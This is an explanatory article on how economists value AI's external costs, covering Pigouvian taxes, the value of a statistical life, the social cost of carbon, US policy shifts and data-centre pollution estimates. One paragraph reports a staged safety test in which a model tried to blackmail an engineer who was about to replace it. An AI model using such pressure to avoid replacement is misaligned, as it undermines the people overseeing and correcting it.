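# The external costs of AI and how economists value them

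## What an external cost is and how economists price one

An external cost, or negative externality, is a cost of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and that the price does not reflect. In the textbook example, a company that buys electricity from a gas plant pays for the fuel, the turbines and the staff, but not for the asthma and earlier deaths that the exhaust causes among people downwind. Building and running artificial intelligence (AI) creates external costs through the electricity it uses, and arguably also through lost jobs, weakened open-source software and public knowledge, and harm from accidents and misuse. The size of these costs matters to anyone deciding where a data centre may go or what it should pay. Economists estimate them with tools originally built to study smoke, dangerous jobs and climate change.

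The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou described the gap between what an activity costs the person who does it and what it costs society, with industrial smoke as one example, though *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that he did not use the word "externality". The paper's own definition requires that the third parties go uncompensated, so a factory that pays its neighbours in full for its soot imposes no external cost on them. Economists also exclude pecuniary effects, which reach people only through changed prices or wages.

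### Why an unpriced harm goes too far

The private marginal cost of an activity is what one more unit costs whoever carries it out. The marginal external cost is what that unit costs everyone else. The social marginal cost is the sum of the two.

Suppose a firm owns a diesel generator and decides each day how many hours to run it. The first hour is worth $100 to the firm, and each further hour is worth $10 less than the one before. Fuel and wear cost the firm $35 an hour. The fumes do $30 of damage an hour to the neighbours.

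| Hour | Worth to the firm | Firm's gain after its $35 cost | Society's gain after the full $65 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $65 | $35 |
| 2 | $90 | $55 | $25 |
| 3 | $80 | $45 | $15 |
| 4 | $70 | $35 | $5 |
| 5 | $60 | $25 | −$5 |
| 6 | $50 | $15 | −$15 |
| 7 | $40 | $5 | −$25 |

The firm runs for as long as each extra hour is profitable, so it stops after seven hours, because an eighth would be worth $30 and cost it $35. Hours five to seven are worth $150 to the firm, but they cost the firm and its neighbours $195 together. Society's gain over the day is therefore $35, compared with $80 if the firm had stopped after four hours.

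If the government charges the firm $30 for every hour it runs, the firm's own cost rises to $65 an hour and it stops after the fourth hour. No official needs to know what electricity is worth to the firm. This charge is a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the marginal external cost. The neighbours still suffer $120 of damage a day, because the hours that cause it are worth more than they cost, even counting the damage. They receive none of the tax money unless the government chooses to pay them.

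But the tax rate has to be roughly right. At $60 an hour, the firm would run for only one hour, and society's gain would drop to $35, the same as with no tax. Faivre and Cen list this among the limits of corrective taxes, which work badly when the social cost is hard to estimate or when the state cannot take into account everything that affects the expected harm.

### Bargaining instead of taxing

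Ronald Coase replied to Pigou in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), arguing that the parties can reach the efficient result by themselves if bargaining is cheap and the law is clear about who has the right to do what.

Suppose the generator has only one neighbour. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the firm must buy permission to run it, and the neighbour will want at least $30 an hour. The firm gains more than that from each of the first four hours and less from the fifth, so it buys four. If instead the firm has the right to run the generator, the neighbour can pay it to stop. The neighbour will offer up to $30 an hour, which is enough to stop the firm running for hours seven, six and five, which earn it $5, $15 and $25, but not hour four, which earns it $35. The generator runs for four hours in both cases, so who holds the right affects who pays whom but not how much smoke there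 is.

If 30,000 residents share the same $30 hourly loss, each loses a tenth of a cent an hour, or about $2.56 a year with the generator running seven hours a day. The yearly total is over $76,000, yet no resident loses enough to make it worth finding out where the fumes come from, let alone hiring a lawyer. If the residents have to pay the firm to stop, each does best by letting the others pay, because those who pay nothing get the same clean air. If the firm has to buy permission from all of them, any one resident can hold out for a very large payment. The problem is worse for carbon dioxide, because many of the victims live in other countries or are not yet born.

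Coase recognized that bargaining often costs too much for markets to resolve every harm. The lasting point of his 1960 paper is that a harm involves two parties, and either may have the cheaper remedy. If double glazing would end a noise problem for $1,000, a charge that leads the firm to spend $50,000 on silencers is wasteful, whoever is morally to blame. An estimate of damage should therefore account for the cheap steps victims could take to protect themselves, and include the cost of those steps.

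### How economists put a price on harm

The $30 in the example was made up. In practice, economists have to work out the figure, and most methods estimate willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm.

Revealed preference methods use people's choices to infer how much they value avoiding a harm. Economists compare the wages of similar workers in jobs with different death rates, and treat the extra pay in the riskier job as the price of the risk. Similarly, if two homes differ only in that one is beside a noisy road, the difference in price is what buyers will pay for quiet. The great strength of these methods is that they rely on choices made with real money. Their main weakness is that they assume people know what they are choosing and have alternatives. Few buyers know the level of fine particles on a street, so house prices can miss most of the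 harm. Risky jobs also differ from safe ones in many other ways, not all of which statisticians can observe.

When there is no market to observe, researchers can use a stated preference survey. They describe a change in some detail, such as a cleaner river or a smaller chance of a fatal illness, along with a way of paying for it, and ask respondents whether they would pay a given sum. This method can value things that don't affect wages or house prices. But respondents don't have to hand over the money, and their answers often vary too little with the size of the benefit. Someone who offers $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death may offer much the same to avoid a risk ten times as large. The first answer implies a value for mortality risk about ten times that of the second, and the researcher has no easy way to tell which to believe.

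Economists use both kinds of evidence to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is people's willingness to pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. On average, the risk would kill one of them. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million to prevent that one death, so the VSL is $10 million. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, do the same calculation with $10 each and get $1 million. They stress that the result is "emphatically not the value of a human life", since nobody in the example has agreed to die in exchange for that amount. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long recommended a central figure of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which would be more than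 $11 million today if adjusted only for inflation.

To price air pollution, analysts estimate how much a source raises the concentration of fine particles where people live. They use epidemiological studies to convert that increase into a change in the risk of death, then multiply the expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL). If a plant raises the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of two million people, the expected result is two deaths a year. At a VSL of $10 million, the external cost of those deaths is $20 million a year.

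The VSL rests on a large body of evidence. Hubbell and Krupnick cite a 2025 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that covered 277 studies from 49 countries. The evidence is weakest when a value measured in one setting is applied to another. Wage studies observe people of working age who face accidents, while particles mostly kill the old and the sick, sometimes years after exposure. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so the measured value would be lower in a poor district than in a rich one. US agencies avoid this difference by using one national average.

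For climate damage the corresponding number is the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Modellers project population, income and emissions for a century or several, run a climate model with and without a small extra pulse of emissions, and convert the difference in warming into lost crops, deaths, flooded property and so on. That gives an extra damage D for each future year t. They then discount each year's damage at a rate r and add up:

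SCC = Σ D(t) / (1 + r)^t

Discounting converts a future sum of money into its value today. Economists usually justify it by noting that a dollar invested today grows, and that later generations will probably be richer and miss a dollar less. The choice of discount rate hardly matters over a few years, but over a century it can matter more than everything else in the model. Damage of $1,000 a hundred years from now has a present value of $138 at 2%, $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%.

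The dispute over the discount rate is partly about evidence and partly about ethics. Those who favour a high rate point to the return the same money could earn elsewhere. Those who favour a low one answer that this return won't help people alive in 2126 unless someone invests the money for them. Others criticise the whole exercise. The National Center for Energy Analytics, in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, calls many of the assumptions arbitrary and the discount rate the most consequential, and the Heritage Foundation (2025) considers the models too sensitive to their inputs to be reliable. They are right that the models are sensitive, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure and to ask for results at several rates.

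Some resources have neither a market price nor a clear link to health or climate. Analysts sometimes fall back on valuing these at replacement cost, which is what it would take to rebuild the resource or substitute for it. If a factory ruins a village well and a new one costs $2 million, they put the loss at $2 million. This figure is easy to obtain and defend, but it measures the cost of a replacement rather than what the water was worth to the villagers. If they would have paid only $500,000 for the water, $2 million overstates the loss. If the water was worth $5 million to them and nobody digs a new well, $2 million greatly understates the loss. Replacement cost is a sound measure only where the substitute is about as good as the original and people would choose to pay for it.

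### Official US values in 2026

US federal agencies have used estimates of the social cost of carbon (SCC) since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The first government-wide values came in 2010 and, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics, put the cost of emissions in 2025 at about $43 a tonne. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the figure to a few dollars. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage and to a figure of roughly $50 a tonne, and in December 2023 EPA raised its estimate to about $190 for emissions in 2020. The value rises with the year of emission, so the Institute for Policy Integrity, which urges decision-makers to use the 2023 figures, gives $210 for 2024.

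Much of that last jump came from a lower discount rate. *Circular A-4*, the White House rulebook for cost-benefit analysis, had told agencies since 2003 to use rates of 3% and 7%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2023 revision replaced these with 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the later 2100s. *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (National Review, 2023) questions why EPA tripled the damage per tonne while projecting less than a third of the earlier total emissions, since an extra tonne should do less harm in a cooler world. The two results are compatible because a lower discount rate and new damage estimates raise the damage per tonne, but the complaint shows how much such choices can change the estimate.

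None of these figures is in official use now. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group that had produced the earlier values. The White House budget office withdrew the 2023 rulebook the next month and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) records. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports a legal objection under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act to that reversal.

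In May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, also told them to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more, and not to put a money value on emissions even where courts require them to count the tonnes. He expected the occasions for a dollar figure to be "few to none". Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that no new figure replaced the $190.

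Clark's stated reason was uncertainty about future growth, population, technology and the discount rate, and about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. That last doubt has no basis in climate science. The other uncertainties are real, but the true damage could as easily be above the old estimates as below them. The economist Michael Greenstone told Friedman of the New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. EPA still publishes the tonnes, which readers can multiply by an estimate of the damage per tonne to get a dollar figure. Resources for the Future's *Pending Deregulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Could Create Significant Negative Health Effects* reports that EPA's 2025 analysis of repealing the power plant standards projected 39 to 123 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. EPA repealed the standards in September 2026.

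Other governments have kept a carbon value, though not always an SCC. Britain's 2021 appraisal guidance set a central value of £241 a tonne for 2020 emissions. Officials based it on the cost of meeting the country's climate targets, not on the damage from emissions. Germany's Federal Environment Agency recommended €300 a tonne for 2024, or €880 if the analyst weights the welfare of present and future generations equally.

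The change came later for fine particles. In January 2026, EPA (2026) announced in its economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from cuts in fine particles and ozone. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, called this a major break from precedent. EPA said that point estimates had conveyed false precision, that national averages of damage per ton don't reflect where the pollution lands and who lives there, and that effects are less certain where the air already meets the federal standard. It promised peer review of any new method, and a spokesperson told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that declining to monetise health effects is not the same as failing to consider them.

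The objection to averages is a good one, and the remedy is to model the location. The argument from the federal standard is weaker. Hubbell, who once led EPA's work on these estimates, and Krupnick reply that the standard is a policy judgement, not a level below which nobody dies, and that expert panels have repeatedly backed a straight-line relationship between concentration and the risk of death, with no safe threshold. They grant that the shape of this relationship is less certain below about 8 micrograms per cubic metre. They also note that EPA applied its new caution to benefits but not to costs. The turbine analysis contains six lines on uncertainty in costs, yet still puts the rule's net savings to industry at between $6 million and $87 million, depending on the discount rate and on how many large turbines companies build. When an analysis gives costs in dollars but only describes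 the benefits, the benefits in effect count as zero.

EPA did not abolish the VSL, which other federal bodies such as the Department of Transportation have also long used. But in the following months, three more major EPA rules, on vehicles, power plants and waste incinerators, discussed health only in qualitative terms. Economists outside government have continued to quantify the health effects. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that recent and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards would cause 95,000 deaths between 2032 and 2050. It also estimated that the health benefits lost from the power plant repeal alone would be worth more than double the savings EPA had claimed.

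## Deciding which costs of AI belong in the account

A price per death or per tonne is no help until the analyst has decided which harms to price. Published lists of AI's costs are a poor guide. Daniel Solove, a law professor who founded the training company TeachPrivacy, calls AI "a major tax on society" and lists higher utility bills, scraped personal data, displaced workers, hours lost to students' misuse of AI, and deaths. Faivre and Cen tabulate possible externalities that include local utility prices, lost payroll tax and cyberattacks. Some of these items make society as a whole poorer. Others make one person poorer and another richer by the same amount, so adding up the whole list gives too large a total. Five questions, asked in order, do most of the sorting:

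1. Does the cost fall on someone outside the deal?
2. Does it use up real resources or welfare, or only move money?
3. Has someone already paid for it, through a permit, a tariff or a court award?
4. What would have happened without AI?
5. Whose losses count?

### Real costs and price effects

The first question excludes costs that people knowingly accept. Solove complains that investors are subsidizing AI services that might not survive in the market. If those services fail, the investors' loss is not external, because they chose the risk. A journal editor who spends evenings weeding out machine-written submissions had no part in any sale, so the second question applies to that time.

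Suppose a town's electricians work 10,000 hours a year for local households at $50 an hour. A data centre arrives, needs 200 of those hours, and bids the wage up to $55. Households now pay $49,000 more for the 9,800 hours they still buy. They also lose about $500 by giving up the other 200 hours, which were worth between $50 and $55 each to them. This leaves them about $49,500 worse off, but the town as a whole is not worse off, because the electricians earn $50,000 more and the 200 hours go to a buyer who values them at $55 or more. This is a pecuniary effect. Fumes from the data centre's generators would be different, because nobody gains the health that the neighbours lose.

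The exact conditions for this cancelling appear in Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. In their model each household cares about what it buys and also about a set of variables, z, that it does not control, such as pollution or the average quality of goods on sale. Firms' profits can depend on z too. The government imposes a small tax, t, and pays each household whatever keeps it exactly as well off as before. If the government has money left over, the original economy was inefficient, because sharing out the surplus would make everyone better off. Starting from no tax, the money left over for each unit of tax is

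dR/dt = Π − B

Here Π is the change in profits caused by changes in z, and B is the extra spending households need to make up for them. Prices drop out of the equation because the amounts bought and sold are equal, so sellers gain what buyers lose from a higher price. People also adjust how much they buy, but for a small price change this hardly affects their welfare, since the last unit was only just worth its price.

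The result holds only if buyers and sellers take prices as given, supply equals demand, and all profits go to people inside the economy.

### When a price effect becomes a real loss

Greenwald and Stiglitz wrote the paper to show that price effects are rarely harmless. When information is imperfect or some markets are missing, which they say describes "for practical purposes, all economies", a price change can alter something in z. Some tax or subsidy could then almost always make everyone better off. They treat monopolies, pollution and distorting taxes the same way, because a price effect also matters when it worsens an existing distortion.

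Missing insurance is the case most relevant to AI. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) state the point in the title of their paper, *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a particular event happens, and no insurer sells one against AI lowering the price of a person's skill. Suppose a worker has a one-in-four chance of losing $20,000. The average loss is $5,000, but the worker would pay $6,500 for full cover. The extra $1,500 is the cost of bearing a risk that an insurer could have spread, and it belongs in the account even if customers gain the whole $20,000.

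Borrowing limits depend on the value of collateral. Suppose several small cloud companies have borrowed against their chips. If one sells its chips in a hurry, the resale price falls and lenders ask the others for repayment, so those companies sell too. Whoever buys the chips gains from the lower price, but there is a real loss when a company abandons a project that was worth more than it cost, or when chips sit idle.

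When a supplier has market power, the loss comes from sales that no longer happen. Suppose a dominant supplier makes a component for $60 and sells it for $100. Demand from AI companies then leads it to charge everyone $120. The supplier gains the extra $20 on each unit it still sells. But customers who value the component at between $100 and $120 now go without, and society loses $40 to $60 on each unit they would have bought.

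Even so, analysts should not count every price change as a cost. The 1986 theorem shows that some helpful intervention exists, but it gives little information about the size of any particular loss, and the paper leaves out the politics of getting a good tax passed. An analyst who includes a price effect should name the market failure and measure only the loss it causes.

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, defines a transfer as money that changes hands without a good or service in return, such as a tax, grant or fine. It lets analysts leave transfers out or enter them as both a cost and a benefit, but warns that the second method distorts the ratio of benefits to costs. A project with benefits of £30 million and costs of £10 million has a ratio of 3. Adding a £40 million transfer to both sides lowers the ratio to 1.4, although the net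 benefit is still £20 million. With either method, analysts must show separately who gains and who loses, because a transfer can matter a great deal to the people involved.

### Charges, baselines and standing

A payment may compensate the victim, make the decision-maker face the cost, or do both. The $30 tax in the generator example does not compensate the neighbours, so an estimate of total damage should still include the fumes. An estimate of how much more to charge the firm should leave them out, because the firm already pays for them through the tax. Faivre and Cen note that a new environmental tax on AI may charge for damage that an existing tax already covers, so they would aim it at harms that nobody yet pays for.

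Electricity tariffs also need checking, because they may already charge data centres for some grid costs. Ohio requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Critics say this protection for other customers has flaws. Only the grid costs that still reach other customers after these payments can be external.

The baseline is the world without the activity, which is easy to confuse with the world before it. *The Green Book 2026* tells analysts to compare each option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. If a single data centre is stopped, the same building may go up in the next county, so stopping it would do little for the climate but would spare the neighbours the noise. For AI as a whole, the baseline still includes search engines, video streaming and ordinary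 cloud computing. Faivre and Cen note that these are hard to separate from AI, since electricity that produces search results also indirectly produces data for training AI.

The decision under review also determines which costs are still avoidable. *The Green Book 2026* excludes sunk costs, which nobody can now change. The emissions from training a finished model therefore should not affect the decision to keep using it, though they are a good guide to the emissions from training the next one.

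Economists must also decide whose losses count. *The Green Book 2026* counts those of United Kingdom residents, with exceptions such as foreign aid. In the United States, the 2023 rulebook gave agencies more room to count effects abroad. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that it did not cover all new rules until January 2025, a month before it was withdrawn. Clark's guidance then returned to a focus on domestic effects for greenhouse gases.

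Counting only the harm within one state or country can make a large external cost look small. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) describes pollution that crossed a state border, so a state that counts only its own residents will miss some of the damage. A national count of the harm from carbon dioxide leaves out most of the people affected. Local figures can be useful, but an estimate of AI's external cost should include everyone AI harms and show the local share separately.

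Most official methods count effects on future people, but at a discount. *The Green Book 2026* discounts ordinary costs at 3.5% a year, falling in steps to 2.5%, and effects on health or life at 1.5%. A £1,000 loss a century from now therefore counts as about £51 today, or £226 if it is a loss of health. A short time horizon can exclude future people altogether. The manual's standard horizon for a regulation is ten years, so an appraisal of an AI safety rule could miss the rule's main benefit unless the department agrees a longer period with the Treasury.

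### Five hard cases

Suppose a translator translates 500,000 words a year and AI lowers the rate from 10 cents a word to 6. The translator loses $20,000, and clients save $20,000. Most of this is a pecuniary effect, though it hurts the translator. Uninsured risk, months without work and damage to health are real costs. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing labour is not in itself an externality, though they think its wider effects may be. In some economists' models, firms automate more than is good for society, but that claim needs its own evidence.

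A $50 million tax break for a data centre is a transfer from other taxpayers to the company. For the country as a whole, it adds nothing to AI's external cost unless it moves the data centre somewhere it does more harm. But a state should count the tax break as a loss to its residents if the shareholders live elsewhere, because a transfer cancels out only when the profits stay inside the economy being measured.

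Whether training a model on a book imposes a cost that belongs in the account depends on what the author lost. Training does not use up the book. An unpaid licence fee is money the company kept and the author did not get, and if the company would have skipped the book rather than pay, the author has not lost even the fee. Sales lost to machine-written books are again mostly a price effect. The real cost is the good books that nobody writes because writing no longer pays. Faivre and Cen treat unpaid use as an externality even where it is lawful, which seems too broad, since a use can be unfair without costing the author anything. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on copyrighted books was fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over pirated copies. An analyst who already counts the authors' loss from that piracy would count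 it twice by adding the settlement.

If a user chose a chatbot and understood the risk, harm to him is a private cost, but harm to his family or to a stranger he injures is external. Often the user could not have understood the risk, and a child certainly could not. Greenwald and Stiglitz offer a way to treat such cases. When buyers know only the average quality on the market, each seller of a worse product lowers that average for everyone, and any small tax that raises it is beneficial. Harms to users who could not understand the risk therefore belong in the account. They should be on a separate line for badly informed choices, because better information or liability may be a better remedy than a tax on all use.

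A rival firm that loses customers has the weakest claim to have its loss counted. Its loss is matched by gains to its competitor and its former customers, and competition would be impossible if every loser could demand compensation. If the winner charged less because it skipped safety work, the resulting accidents are an external cost, but the rival's lost sales still are not.

### What the usual assessments leave out

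Gross domestic product (GDP) measures paid output. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in September 2025 that AI would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It based the projection on the share of tasks AI could take on and the labour costs AI would save. Such a figure does not subtract deaths from power plant exhaust or the harm from a warmer climate. Some harms can even add to GDP, because it counts paid work to repair the damage from a cyberattack. It does not count the editor's unpaid evenings. GDP also leaves out some external benefits, so its omissions do not all favour AI. *The Green Book 2026* tells analysts not to compare options by their effect on GDP, mainly because most proposals are too small to have a visible effect.

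Company sustainability reports supply some of the missing data, but they give emissions in tonnes rather than money, and usually for the whole company rather than for AI alone. Their carbon totals also don't show who breathes the soot from power plants. In its 2025 environmental report, Google stated that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than the year before, while their energy emissions fell by 12%. The fall relied on contract-based accounting, which lets a company count clean power it buys under contract as its own, even if the plants near its data centre burn gas. Such a contract reduces actual emissions if it leads someone to build a wind farm, but if the wind farm would have existed anyway, only the company's reported emissions fall. Even without contracts, the emissions estimate depends on whether the analyst uses the average emissions of a region's plants or those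 of the plants that respond to extra demand.

Safety reports describe what a model can do and how it behaves in tests. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 found that in 84% of runs of one staged scenario, the model tried to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it. The testers had deliberately left it few other options. To estimate an external cost from this result, an analyst would need to know how often such a situation arises in real use, how often the attempt succeeds and how much harm follows. The report was meant to inform a decision about release, and it did not put a money value on any of this. A high rate in a contrived test may correspond to a very small expected loss, or to a large one if millions of people use the model.

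### Double counting and missing baselines

Double counting usually starts with following one harm through several stages and adding them up, so the rule is to count each loss once, at one stage. Faivre and Cen's entry for labour lists job loss, weaker purchasing power, greater reliance on social support and lower payroll tax revenue. They give no dollar total, and adding the four together would count the same loss more than once. A worker's lost gross wage already includes the lost tax and purchasing power, and unemployment benefit is a transfer that replaces part of that wage. Similarly, if homes near a noisy data centre sell for less, the fall in price already includes some of what the neighbours would pay for quiet.

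The same error can make a cost look too small, as it can with Google's 12%. Suppose a region gets 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity from wind and 900 from gas plants, which emit 360,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A company uses 100 gigawatt-hours, claims the wind power by contract and reports zero emissions. Everyone else applies the regional average, which also includes the wind, and reports a total of 324,000 tonnes. The gas plants emit the other 36,000 tonnes too, but nobody reports them. To avoid this, the other customers would have to use an average that leaves out the wind power.

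A cost estimate that lacks a baseline compares conditions before and after AI's growth and attributes the change to AI. Faivre and Cen, for example, argue that data centres raise electricity prices and cite reports of a 267% rise in five years. Fuel costs, plant closures, weather and general inflation also affect power prices, and the rise will look especially steep if the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and gas was cheap. If prices would have risen by 200% without data centres, then data centres made power about 22% more expensive than it would otherwise have been, which would still be a large effect but much smaller than 267%.

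## Air pollution and carbon from data centre electricity

Data centres get most of their power from the public grid, where many plants burn gas or coal. Economists have estimated the damage from such plants' emissions in money terms for decades, so there are better figures for this part of AI's external cost than for most others. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) puts the damage from powering about 2,800 US data centres at $24.6 billion in 2025, with $20.0 billion from carbon dioxide and $4.6 billion from air pollution.

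Muller calls the total gross external damages (GED). GED is the money value of an industry's pollution damage before subtracting what the industry pays for abatement or permits, so it does not measure how much more the industry ought to pay. His figures cover every kind of data centre, including many that do no AI work.

### From kilowatts to dollars

Muller started from a commercial database that lists the power of each site in kilowatts, and converted it to megawatt-hours (MWh) a year:

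MWh = (kW / 1,000) × PUE × 8,760 × load factor

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the power used by the whole building divided by the power used by its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. The load factor is the average share of its capacity a site uses over the 8,760 hours in a year. Muller set it at 55% on the advice of S&P Global, which publishes the database. The result was 251 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 251 million MWh, between 5% and 6% of US electricity generation.

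To get emissions, he multiplied each site's electricity use by the average emission rate of its grid region:

Emissions = MWh × (emissions of all plants in the region / MWh from all plants in the region)

The denominator of the emission rate includes wind, solar, hydro and nuclear power, which lowers the rate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the only remaining step is to multiply the tonnes by a social cost of carbon (SCC). Muller used an SCC of about $190 per tonne. His $20.0 billion estimate corresponds to roughly 105 million tonnes, or 420 kilograms per MWh.

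Air pollution takes more work because its harm depends on who is downwind. Muller used a model called AP4, which estimates how sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other emissions form fine particles and how much the concentration rises in each county. It then calculates deaths for each age group:

Deaths = population × baseline death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM))

ΔPM is the increase in fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre, and β measures how steeply the risk of death rises with it. Suppose data centres add 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre to the air breathed by a million people, 10,000 of whom would die in a normal year. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives two values of β from COBRA, an EPA screening model. The low value, 0.0064, implies 3.2 extra deaths a year, and the high value, 0.0113, implies 5.7. Muller values each death at $10 million, so the damage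 would be $32 million or $57 million a year.

Muller's air pollution figure leaves out non-fatal illness, because he wanted to avoid double counting when a person has asthma attacks and later dies. It also leaves out ozone and the exhaust from data centres' own generators, so it is probably too low.

### What moves the total

The price of carbon matters more to Muller's result than anything he assumes about data centres:

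| Assumption changed | Total damage in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | $24.6 billion |
| SCC of $50 instead of $190 | $9.9 billion |
| Load factor of 75% instead of 55% | $33.6 billion |
| Steeper link between particles and deaths | $30.7 billion |

His range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time. Combining the higher load factor with the steeper link would give about $42 billion.

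The electricity total is also uncertain. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated 192 TWh for 2024 from shipments of servers and chips, and projected a 22% rise to about 234 TWh in 2025. Their figures exclude cryptocurrency mining, while Muller's 251 TWh includes about 51 TWh of it. Without mining, Muller's total is about 15% below their 2025 projection. Canary Media reports a much higher estimate of nearly 313 TWh, which would raise the damage to about $31 billion at Muller's average damage per MWh.

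The average damage is $98 per MWh, which is $24.6 billion divided by 251 million MWh. Muller's main table gives $101, but another table in the paper gives $98. Damage per MWh varies widely between states. In six of the ten states whose data centres do the most damage, it exceeds the average price that commercial customers pay for power. In Nebraska, the damage is $140 and the price is $88. Virginia and Texas have cheaper power than most states and together cause 30% of the national damage, mainly because they host so many data centres.

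Muller compares damage with the data-hosting industry's contribution to each state's GDP. The ratio is highest in North Dakota, where damage is more than five times the industry's contribution. This is because the industry's recorded output there is very small. Damage per MWh in the state is about $102, close to the national average.

### The damage from one site, one prompt and one agent task

A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW) uses 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 MWh a year. At $98 per MWh, the damage is about $86 million. Muller's figures give these results for the same load in different states:

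| Location | Damage per MWh | Yearly damage, SCC of $190 | Yearly damage, SCC of $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average | $98 | $86 million | $34 million |
| Oregon | $66 | $58 million | $21 million |
| Virginia | $92 | $81 million | $33 million |
| Tennessee | $148 | $130 million | $57 million |

A site advertised as 100 MW will often do less damage than this. If the 100 MW refers to computing equipment, the site uses about 552,000 MWh a year at a load factor of 55% and a PUE of 1.145, the average that Smith and colleagues estimate for AI facilities in 2024. That electricity use causes about $54 million in damage. Multiplying the advertised capacity by 8,760 hours can easily overstate the cost by half.

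A single chatbot prompt does very little damage. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. At $98 per MWh, generating that electricity does about 0.006 cents of damage, or 0.002 cents with the lower SCC. A person who sent 50 such prompts a day for a year would do about a dollar of damage. These figures slightly overstate the effect of sending one more prompt, because the 0.6 watt-hours includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

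AI agents use far more electricity than chatbots. An agent that writes and tests software calls the model repeatedly, usually with a long record of its earlier work. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that a typical chatbot request contains about 750 to 1,050 tokens, or word fragments, while the median request in GitHub's Copilot coding agent contains 68,000. The system had already processed and stored about 63,000 of those tokens, so it had to process only 5,000 more. The agent's answers were also two to three times as long as a chatbot's.

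If each of the agent's calls uses 2.5 watt-hours, about four times as much as the chatbot prompt, and a long task takes 400 calls, the task uses 1 kilowatt-hour. That causes about 10 cents of damage, or 4 cents with the lower social cost of carbon.

The 10-cent damage estimate may be much too low, because the system also uses energy to read back stored text. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) included this energy in an estimate based on records of real coding work, and its total was about 25 times that of another estimator, EcoLogits. If the 10 cents is too low by the same factor, the task does about $2.45 of damage. Energy use also depends heavily on how people use agents. Starting each task without the history of earlier ones would have cut the paper's estimate by about 60%.

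Energy estimates should include failed attempts. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes measurements by Panigrahy and Tyagi, who divided the energy used in all attempts by the number of goals achieved. Agent workflows used about four times as much energy per goal achieved as single calls on the same tasks, but they used less when a call to a software tool replaced a long piece of generated text.

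### Which power plants respond to the extra demand

The dollar figures so far assume that a data centre's power comes from the average plant in its region. But the plants that produce more when a new customer connects often have a different emission rate, called the marginal emission rate. Suppose a region gets 900 gigawatt-hours a year from hydroelectric dams and 100 from gas plants that emit 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The average emission rate is 40 kilograms per megawatt-hour. A new data centre needs another 10 gigawatt-hours a year, and the dams already use all the water they have, so the gas plants supply it. This adds 4,000 tonnes of emissions a year, but a calculation using the average rate would give only 400.

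Muller justifies the average rate by treating data centres as ordinary load served mostly by plants that run all the time. This is a reasonable way to divide up the pollution from existing plants, but it does not show that a steady load causes average emissions. If a data centre shut down, grid operators would cut output hour by hour at the plants that are most expensive to run, which are rarely wind farms or nuclear plants.

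Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, note that gas plants, and to a lesser extent coal plants, often meet extra electricity demand in the United States. Their figures imply emissions of about 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh for gas and 950 for coal. Muller's average for data centres is 420 kilograms, so his national estimate of climate damage would change little if gas plants met all the extra demand, but would more than double if coal plants did. In Oregon, where his average is about 310 kilograms, using only gas plants would raise the estimate by about 30%.

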